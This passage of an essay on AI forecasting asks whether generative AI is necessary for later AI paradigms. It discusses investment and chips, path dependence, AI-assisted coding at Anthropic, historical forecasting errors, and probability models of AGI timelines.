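A developer could test the first half of that route now by training a system with no human examples and entering it in ARC-AGI-3. The system would only need to match Astra on games that involve no language. StochasticGoose is far from doing so, having used 14,000 actions for each level it completed.

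## Money, tools and lock-in: how generative AI shapes whatever follows it

David Silver's company wants to do without human data, but it plans to use Google's data centres, and Google is building so many of them in large part because of generative AI. The fourth premise is about this kind of dependence. Later systems could get their money, chips and tools from generative AI even if they share none of its methods. But the success of generative AI could also draw researchers and investment away from those systems.

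### Dynamos and microscopes

Economists describe two kinds of invention that make later ones easier. A general-purpose technology spreads through much of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts its users to invent things of their own. The electric dynamo did all of this. Factory owners first used electricity to replace the belts that carried motion from a steam engine to each machine, then found they could also lay out their factories differently. An invention in the method of inventing, such as the compound microscope, makes research itself more productive.

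In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI belongs in either group or is more like the light bulb, which made people more productive as it spread but had little further direct effect once every workplace had one. They conclude there is a strong case for placing it in both groups.

Continual improvement is the easiest part of the case to make. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Adoption was harder to show. In surveys from 2024 and 2025, about 9% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, while 72% of the mostly large companies in a McKinsey survey used it for at least one business function. Both figures cover all kinds of AI and are more than a year old.

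The evidence about research is more mixed. Scientists accounted for 6.4% of requests to Anthropic's model Claude, about seven times their 0.9% share of American jobs. However, tasks directly related to scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of all requests. Baily and colleagues also point to a 50% rise in AI patents that began in 2018, soon after the transformer appeared. This is weak evidence, because a patent about AI isn't necessarily one that AI helped to produce. American patents also usually take about two years to grant, so inventors must have applied for many of those issued in 2018 before the transformer appeared.

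In an early draft, Baily and colleagues cited a study that seemed to provide much better evidence, reporting that discovery in materials science had sped up greatly. They removed it after the author's university questioned whether the work was genuine, and they say credible evidence of this kind is still needed.

Neither label would make generative AI a prerequisite for what comes after it. Baily and colleagues count machine learning in general as an invention in the method of inventing, and their examples include a program that used reinforcement learning to control the magnets in an experimental fusion reactor. Researchers therefore already had powerful AI tools that were not generative.

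### Code written by language models

Programming is the clearest case of generative AI helping to build its successors. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few percent at most before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic reported both figures about its own product, and it used its own models to rate who led the work.

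Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in research. That is compatible with these numbers because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes up 40 days of a 100-day project, and Claude does it ten times as fast. The project still takes 64 days, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if Claude wrote the code instantly, the other 60 days would remain. To double the speed of the whole project, Claude would also have to save time on choosing experiments, waiting for results or working out what they mean.

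Better AI could also help researchers make still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that such feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. In a loop that can't sustain itself, a 10% improvement in the tools might lead to a further improvement of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and the sum of these gains would never exceed 20%. If each improvement led to another at least as large, the process would continue until something else stopped it.

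A tool that speeds up ordinary programming might still be poor at finding the new principles that a different kind of AI would need. Baily and colleagues describe a dispute about a generative model that learned the board game Othello from records of moves, without being given the rules. It played sensibly in situations it had not seen in training. Some researchers concluded that it had formed a model of the game, while others thought it relied on rules of thumb. Baily and colleagues consider the difference crucial for science, since a system with only rules of thumb can't produce the laws behind them.

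Sutton's programmers can use a coding assistant as easily as Anthropic's can, so this help isn't limited to people who build language models. But human programmers wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code until early 2025, and without generative AI a laboratory could hire more programmers or take longer. The argument from tools therefore supports the claim that generative AI speeds up later AI research, and so far the speedup seems fairly modest.

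### Paying for the chips

Baily and colleagues use the light bulb as an example of an invention with limited effects, but note that demand for electric light led to central power stations. Those stations could also run factory motors, although a motor works very differently from a bulb. Demand for generative AI could similarly pay for data centres that a successor would use.

Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% from about $410 billion in 2025. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but AI is the main reason for the increase.

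This equipment would suit some new methods better than others. Graphics chips perform many identical calculations at once, which is what large neural networks need. DreamerV3 and AlphaZero learned on graphics chips or similar hardware. A successor based on neural networks could probably move into existing data centres easily, and *New Paradigms Won't Save You* relies on this when it predicts that a new method would scale up quickly.

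Other methods would benefit less from graphics chips. Some of the best early programs for the ARC-AGI puzzles had no neural network. They searched through combinations of 100 to 200 simple operations, and branching searches are often better suited to ordinary processors. A system that learns from one experience at a time, as Sutton wants, also gives a graphics chip less to do in parallel than one that trains on thousands of texts at once. The chips are becoming more specialised too. According to Baily and colleagues, Nvidia began to adapt its designs to deep learning in 2016 and to generative AI in 2022. Buildings and power supplies can serve a wider range of methods.

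A successor could benefit even if generative AI turned out to be a bad investment. Telephone companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. By late 2002, one consulting firm estimated that only 10% of the long-distance fibres in Europe and North America carried any signals, and that those fibres used only 10% of their available wavelengths, so about 1% of the total capacity was in use. Investors lost money, but anyone who needed fibre could buy it cheaply, because creditors were soon trying to sell unused networks for a tiny fraction of their cost.

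Chips lose value faster than fibre. In 2007 a $349 Nvidia graphics card performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and in 2024 a $299 card performed 15.1 trillion. The price of a trillion calculations a second fell from $1,163 to $20, or about 70% every five years. A laboratory that bought today's chips cheaply in 2031 would be getting old equipment, so generative AI helps a successor most if the successor arrives soon.

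### How an early lead becomes permanent

Chips designed for the leading method make that method cheaper, which attracts more users and pays for more such chips. This is an example of path dependence, in which early choices tend to fix later ones because switching becomes costly. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gave the standard model of this process.

In the model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose technology A or technology B for good. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, so a buyer's payoff is

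*payoff = starting value + r · (number of earlier adopters)*

where *r* is the improvement from each adoption. Suppose the buyers are laboratories that all have the same needs. A starts at 10 and improves by 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 9 and improves by 2. The first laboratory chooses A, because 10 is more than 9. The second compares 11 with 9 and also chooses A, as does everyone after it. Ten laboratories get a total of 145 from A, but they would have got 180 if they had all chosen B. None of them made a mistake, since A was the better choice for each laboratory when it had to decide.

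A subsidy of slightly more than 1 to the first laboratory would have been enough to get every laboratory to adopt B. After ten laboratories have adopted A, the next one would need a subsidy of more than 11 to choose B.

Chance becomes important when buyers differ. Suppose half of the laboratories naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each values its favourite at 10 and the other technology at 7.5, and both technologies improve by 1 with each adoption. One possible run goes like this:

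| Laboratory | Natural preference | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 8.5 | A | 3 |
| 6 | B | 11.5 | 11 | A | 4 |

The sixth laboratory prefers B but chooses A, because A's lead now outweighs its preference. From then on, every laboratory chooses A. Whichever technology first gets three adoptions ahead wins permanently, so each has an even chance at the start. If the first laboratory prefers A, A's chance of winning rises to two-thirds.

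W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute wrote in the abstract of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that expectations can make lock-in worse. This seems likely in AI, where investors may fund language models partly because they expect everyone else to.

The basic model leaves out several things that could help a rival. Its buyers can't wait, and nobody owns either technology or has a reason to sell it at a loss. AI investors, however, can fund years of research on an unpopular method in the hope of owning the result. Arthur also points out that if both technologies eventually stop improving with use, they can share the market.

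In one of his examples, steam, petrol and electric cars competed in the 1890s. Petrol gained a small lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the time. Large manufacturers then switched to petrol and increased its lead. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam engine could have been about as light and cheap to run as the petrol engines of the day. But only electric cars came back, partly because makers of laptops and phones had paid for better batteries. A technology can therefore lose badly and still return with parts that another industry has paid for.

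Some economists think people use "lock-in" too loosely. A reference article on FindLaw reserves the term for cases in which a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching wouldn't cost much. AI doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions, since no rival to language models has yet proved better for general work. Arthur would presumably reply that nobody can know how good an undeveloped method would have become.

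### Why light water won

Nuclear power shows how hard it is to settle such a dispute, even decades later. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to cool the core and slow neutrons. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, starts from the view that light water is inferior to some other designs and argues that it won mainly because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. By the time its rivals were ready for the civilian market, light water was too far ahead. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* accepts this account and adds that gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power.

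The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) gives a simpler explanation. The government tested several designs in experimental and demonstration reactors, and light water proved the cheapest and most reliable. It concentrated on light water only after the other designs failed in a second round of demonstrations.

These tests suggest that light water didn't win by luck alone. But they compared the designs after the Navy had paid to improve one of them, so they can't show how the others would have performed with the same investment. The rivals also had little time to catch up, because American utilities bought all their commercial reactors between 1963 and 1975.

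Comparisons between language models and other kinds of AI, such as GPT-6 Astra and StochasticGoose, have the same problem.

### Did language models delay everything else?

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". His first reason was that OpenAI had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their research. His second was that excitement over language models, which he thinks lead away from AGI, had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" for everything else.

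The secrecy probably comes from profit more than from language models. Any method that earned billions would give companies a reason to hide how it worked. Research also stayed more open than Chollet feared, since DeepSeek published the method behind R1 in some detail seven months later.

To support his second reason, Chollet says that in 2015 and 2016 a thousand times fewer people worked on AI but progress was faster because they explored more directions. Taken literally, that figure also weakens his case, because even if 99% of today's researchers work on language models, the remaining 1% would be ten times as many people as the entire field had then. They might still struggle to get computing power, good colleagues or attention, but research outside language models can grow even as its share of the field shrinks.

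Ilya Sutskever's account gives Chollet some support. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and expects another age of research from 2026. If he is right, the field did neglect new ideas for about five years. But it also gained much larger computers for testing them in that time, so the neglect may have delayed progress by less than five years.

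We can test part of Chollet's claim with dates. Suppose the damage began with ChatGPT in November 2022. Nobody had built AGI by then, so a five-year delay would rule out AGI before November 2027, and a ten-year delay would rule it out before November 2032. If somebody builds AGI before one of these dates, the corresponding estimate was too high. Both dates would be earlier if the damage began earlier. If AGI arrives later, that won't prove Chollet right, because AGI might just be hard to build.

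Better evidence would come from counting the people, money and computing power that went to other methods before and after 2022, in absolute terms. This is harder because companies rarely publish their failures. Chollet says the big laboratories had tried his puzzles and kept quiet about their bad results.

AMI Labs and Silver's company show that rivals to generative AI can now raise money, although the money came more than three years after ChatGPT. They could also provide another test of whether the generative AI boom delayed cognitive AI. If one of them builds cognitive AI from ideas and hardware that were available in 2018, Chollet will have a strong case that the field wasted years. If the company needs 2026 chips or large amounts of code written by language models, the boom probably helped more than it hurt.

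Chollet's view of his puzzles fits the second possibility better. In the same interview, he predicted that a winning system would probably have to combine a language model, or something like one, with a deeper search through possible programs. The language model would then be a useful part of the next system, which doesn't fit the description of it as an off-ramp.

### Other buyers for the same chips

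The video game business paid for this hardware before generative AI did, and other uses could have driven its expansion. In 2007 Nvidia made it much easier to use graphics chips for other calculations, which programmers had previously had to disguise as graphics. Baily and colleagues also describe how Amazon, Google, Facebook and Netflix were using machine learning on a large scale years before ChatGPT, to forecast demand, rank search results and recommend products. Better recommendations, self-driving cars or drug design might have justified large data centres too.

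These businesses would probably have spent much less. Suppose they had supported only a tenth of the spending that the four technology companies plan for 2026, and for simplicity that all of it went on chips. At constant prices, they would have needed ten years to buy the same amount of computing power. If chips had kept getting cheaper at the rate of 2007 to 2024, they would have reached that amount in the sixth year. Prices might have fallen more slowly without generative AI, but most of the fall came before the boom.

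A successor that needed all of that computing power would then arrive several years later. That delay would matter a lot to companies and governments planning for the 2030s, but it doesn't make generative AI a prerequisite.

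## What the order of technologies tells forecasters

Governments and companies planning for the 2030s would like to treat generative AI as a milestone. If cognitive AI must come after generative AI, the arrival of generative AI should help them estimate when cognitive AI will come. But two of the best-known predictions about the order in which machines would master human work now look wrong.

### Creative work and copied brains

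Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how readily computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. They labelled 70 by hand as automatable or not, then extended their judgements to the rest with a statistical model trained on nine features of each job, such as originality, negotiation and finger dexterity. They expected a wave of automation to replace most drivers, office clerks and factory workers, followed by a "technological plateau". They expected creative and social work to be automated last, because the engineering problems it posed were unlikely to be solved within a decade or two. They estimated a 3.8% chance of automation for writers, 4.2% for developers of software applications, 4.7% for mathematicians and 8.2% for graphic designers.

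Within about ten years, chatbots and image generators could do parts of all four jobs, while most lorries still had drivers. The forecast hasn't strictly failed, because its probabilities refer to whole occupations over an unspecified number of years, and people still work as writers and programmers. But Frey and Osborne also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, which put creative tasks much too late.

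Frey and Osborne thought the main obstacle to automating creative work was that people can't state what makes a joke or a painting good clearly enough for a programmer to encode it. People still can't, but generative models learn from huge numbers of examples and from people's ratings, so nobody has to write the standard down. Frey and Osborne came close to predicting this. They wrote that large databases of code might eventually let algorithms learn to program, and that a machine would need a very rich store of knowledge to make a subtle joke.

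In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated automation. They accepted that computers now had the material to make jokes, but doubted that recombining old work would lead to radical breakthroughs. They pointed out that Marcel Duchamp didn't get the idea of exhibiting a urinal by analysing impressionist paintings. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, they expected creative workers to face more competition and lower wages rather than wholesale replacement. They also suspected that language models were already near their limit, partly because it wasn't clear that anyone would pay for much more computing power, a doubt that the boom in data-centre spending has since removed.

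The economist Robin Hanson instead expected brain emulations, the digital copies of particular brains that Bostrom also considered, to arrive before any other human-level AI. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he estimated that the computers, brain scans and cell models emulations require would probably be good enough within roughly a century.

He expected other kinds of AI to take longer because veteran researchers had reported slow progress. He told Gizmodo that when he asked them how far their own subfields had come in the past twenty years, they typically said 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

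Language models have since improved far faster than the veterans' answers implied, but emulation is still a long way off. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), no method can yet record every signal from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers can simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's on one graphics chip, but they lack the data to make such models accurate.

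*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson later acknowledging that AI might take "more alien forms". But in 2024 he still expected emulations to come before other cheap AGI, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* He could still be right if current methods stall for several decades, but the order he predicted looks much less likely than it did.

Two famous mistakes have a common cause, although they don't show how often such forecasts fail. Frey and Osborne judged how hard creative work would be to automate by how hard it is to write down rules of taste. Hanson judged how long AI would take by how quickly researchers had been improving the methods of the time. In both cases, another route turned out to be faster.

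### Waiting for the last condition

Forecasters can also list what a technology needs and estimate when each item will be ready. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, did this for brain emulation. In his model, the arrival date is the latest of three others:

*T(emulation) = max( T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience) )*

If computers are ready in 2060, scanners in 2040 and the neuroscience in 2050, emulation arrives in 2060. Getting the scanners ten years earlier would not change that date.

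Sandberg didn't know any of these dates, so he had a computer draw them at random 100,000 times. For hardware, each run drew a level of detail for the simulation, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing. For scanning, it drew a year within the next 30 when serious work would begin, then added a delay, typically around a decade. Serious work on the neuroscience began in the same year, but its delay varied much more because nobody knows how hard it is to turn a scan into a working model.

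Among the runs in which emulation arrived, the median arrival date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last condition to be met in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These shares depend heavily on the inputs. When Sandberg used another set of historical computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51% of runs and hardware in 32%. He advised readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses.

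A model like this still helps us see which facts matter. If we add generative AI to a similar list of conditions for cognitive AI, it can't be the last one met because it already exists, so the forecast depends entirely on the others. But generative AI could bring forward the arrival of cognitive AI by helping researchers meet them.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can estimate the chance of meeting each requirement by a deadline and multiply the probabilities, instead of dating each requirement. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Each of their probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which is a higher bar than the definition of AGI used here.

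| Step | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
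| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by that date at about 10% to 45%. Ten steps would need an average probability of about 79% to give even a 10% chance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they ask whether they have treated the question fairly.

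The main danger is that a step may have a substitute. If ten steps each have a 60% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten is about 0.6%. If there are two independent ways to complete each step, each with a 60% chance, a step fails only when both ways fail, which happens 16% of the time. Each step then has an 84% chance of success, and the chance of completing all ten is about 17%. With three independent ways per step, it is about 52%.

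Real alternatives are seldom independent. If one method of training robots fails because nobody can build a good enough hand, another will probably fail for the same reason. Suppose the second method has only a 20% chance of working once the first has failed. Each step then has a 68% chance of success, and the chance that all the steps succeed is about 2%. So a forecaster has to know how likely the alternatives are to fail together, as well as how many there are.

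Some of the steps in the essay, such as avoiding a war, also have no obvious alternative. If we give only the five technical steps a second independent chance, with the same probability as the first, the overall probability rises from 0.4% to about 3.6%. Even if all five were certain, the other steps would limit it to 38%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they chose generic steps to avoid ruling out other routes. This is a good answer for the first step, because "the algorithms" could be of any kind, and giving that step a second chance would count the same possibilities twice. It is a weaker answer for the steps on fast learning and robots. An AI that could do research on a computer might design better robots, or better ways to train them, after people had failed. Pretraining also partly substitutes for fast learning, since a system that starts from human examples needs less practice.

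The essay's list doesn't include generative AI. A forecaster who considered it a prerequisite could add it as an eleventh step, but its probability is now 100%, so multiplying it in wouldn't change the overall probability.

### What changes when generative AI arrives

The arrival of generative AI gave some forecasters more reason than others to revise their forecasts for cognitive AI. Imagine three people in 2015 who all think generative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2025 and that, if it does, cognitive AI has a 30% chance of following by 2040. They disagree only about the chance of cognitive AI by 2040 if generative AI doesn't arrive by 2025.

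| Belief about generative AI | Chance of cognitive AI by 2040 if generative AI doesn't arrive by 2025 | Forecast in 2015 | Forecast after it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no difference | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| It speeds things up | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Cognitive AI by 2040 needs it by 2025 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The person who believed in necessity doubles their forecast, and the person who expected no effect keeps theirs the same. All the forecasters end up at 30%, because they already agreed on the chance of cognitive AI once generative AI exists. Someone forecasting the date of cognitive AI today therefore doesn't need to settle whether it needed generative AI. It is more useful to estimate how much work remains now that generative AI exists.

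Forecasts about particular companies still depend on which version of the claim is true. If generative AI is strictly necessary, a laboratory like David Silver's can't succeed without it. If it is practically necessary, the laboratory will probably run out of time or money before it succeeds. If generative AI only speeds up progress, the laboratory has a real chance but will probably finish later than its rivals. An investor can't judge the laboratory's chances just from knowing that generative AI came first.

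### Not enough, but perhaps still needed

Surveys of researchers seem to offer forecasters a shortcut. In a 2025 survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), about three quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Models have improved a great deal since then, so some respondents may have changed their minds, but Genewein and colleagues described much the same consensus in 2026.

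Such results concern whether current approaches are enough for AGI, not whether AGI needs them. They therefore don't show that the field will have to abandon language models, though people sometimes cite them as evidence for this. Neither flour nor jam is enough on its own to make bread, but bread needs flour and doesn't need jam. A survey limited to whether each ingredient is enough would get the same answer for both, so it couldn't show which one bread needs.

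Spivack and colleagues want to build on language models and Voss wants to replace them, but they could all have given the AAAI panel the same answer. A survey that distinguished their views would have to ask whether, and by when, anyone could build AGI without pretraining on human-made data.

Forecasters could also make the opposite mistake of concluding that generative AI can't lead to more advanced cognitive AI because another route exists. Proof of another route would show that generative AI isn't necessary, but generative AI might still be enough by itself.

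### How long a new paradigm might take

AGI could still be near even if current methods aren't enough to reach it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* in May 2026. He considers how big an advance AGI would need and estimates the wait from how long ago the last advance of that size occurred.

His method is Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Suppose today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one big advance and the next. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so if we are in the last quarter, those nine years make up at least three quarters of the gap and at most three years remain. In general, if the last advance is *a* years old,

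*P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)*

This gives an even chance of another advance as important as the transformer within nine years. An advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years and an even chance within 16. He notes that his 25% estimates, of three to five years, roughly match the timelines of people who expect language models to reach AGI by themselves.

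The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on which advance we count. The table also applies the rule to the other advances on Alexander's list. The last column assumes that AGI needs two new advances of the same size and that such advances come at a steady but unknown average rate. The chance of getting both in time is then the square of the chance of getting one.

| Last comparable advance | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within | Chance of one within 10 years | Chance of two within 10 years |
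|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, 2024 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% | 69% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 16 months | 4 years | 71% | 51% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% | 28% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | about 5 years | 16 years | 38% | 15% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | about 20 years | 59 years | 14% | 2% |

Someone who thinks AGI needs an advance as fundamental as the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers, should expect a much longer wait than someone who thinks it needs only another trick like chain-of-thought reasoning. We can't use Lindy's Law to determine which of them is right, because that depends on what current systems are missing.

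The assumption that one more advance will be enough matters nearly as much. If AGI needs two advances as big as the transformer, the time to a 25% chance of AGI rises from three years to nine, and the time to an even chance rises from nine years to about 22. If each of the six unsolved problems in the Effective Altruism Forum post needed its own transformer-sized advance, the chance of making all six advances within ten years would be about 2%. But one good idea might solve several of the problems, just as the transformer improved translation, writing and programming.

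The rule also allows very long waits, which Alexander mentions only briefly. If the latest advance is nine years old, there is a 10% chance that the next is more than 81 years away. On his own list, the multi-layer perceptron was nine years old in 1976, so the rule would have given an even chance of another such advance by 1985. If modern deep learning was the next one, it took until 2010. The rule gives about a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so this one case doesn't refute it, but a forecaster in 1976 who considered only the 25% and 50% points would have been far too optimistic.

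Alexander expects the next wait to be shorter than the rule suggests. New ideas may be getting harder to find, but the number of researchers is growing unusually fast, and AI systems will increasingly help them. He also thinks that if scaling stops working, the big laboratories will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have and find one that works.

That last claim seems too optimistic. Alexander himself says that laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. If so, most of the extra researchers aren't looking for the next paradigm yet, and any they have proposed may have had little testing. But somebody may already have published the crucial idea. Few people in 2017 could have known how important the transformer would become, so they wouldn't have known to start counting again from that year.

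Alexander's estimates depend less on whether AGI will be built on generative AI. If AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer, it might share much of its design with today's models, whereas if it needs one as big as deep learning, it might share very little. Yet the 25% point only moves from three years in the first case to about five in the second. Someone who is sure that generative AI is a dead end can therefore still expect AGI fairly soon.

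The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes combines these views. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he wrote that he expected language models to fall short of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world. But he thought nobody could be confident that such AI was more than 10 or 20 years away. AI research had changed enormously over the previous 10 or 20 years, and he thought another 10 or 20 could be enough for researchers to invent, refine and scale up a method that barely existed yet.

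In June 2026 Byrnes added that he regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs keep getting better but aren't going to take over the world. Language models might similarly keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. A forecaster who shares his view shouldn't treat higher benchmark scores as progress towards transformative AI unless the benchmarks test those missing abilities.

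Byrnes also disagrees with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about hardware, which may affect the date of transformative AI more than their dispute over language models does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, many thousands of times what one graphics chip can do. Byrnes thinks a single good chip can already do more calculations a second than a brain. If he is right, a laboratory that had the correct algorithm could build transformative AI with no more computing power than GPT-4 used, and perhaps much less. It would hardly need the data centres that generative AI has paid for, and the rest of the world might get very little warning.
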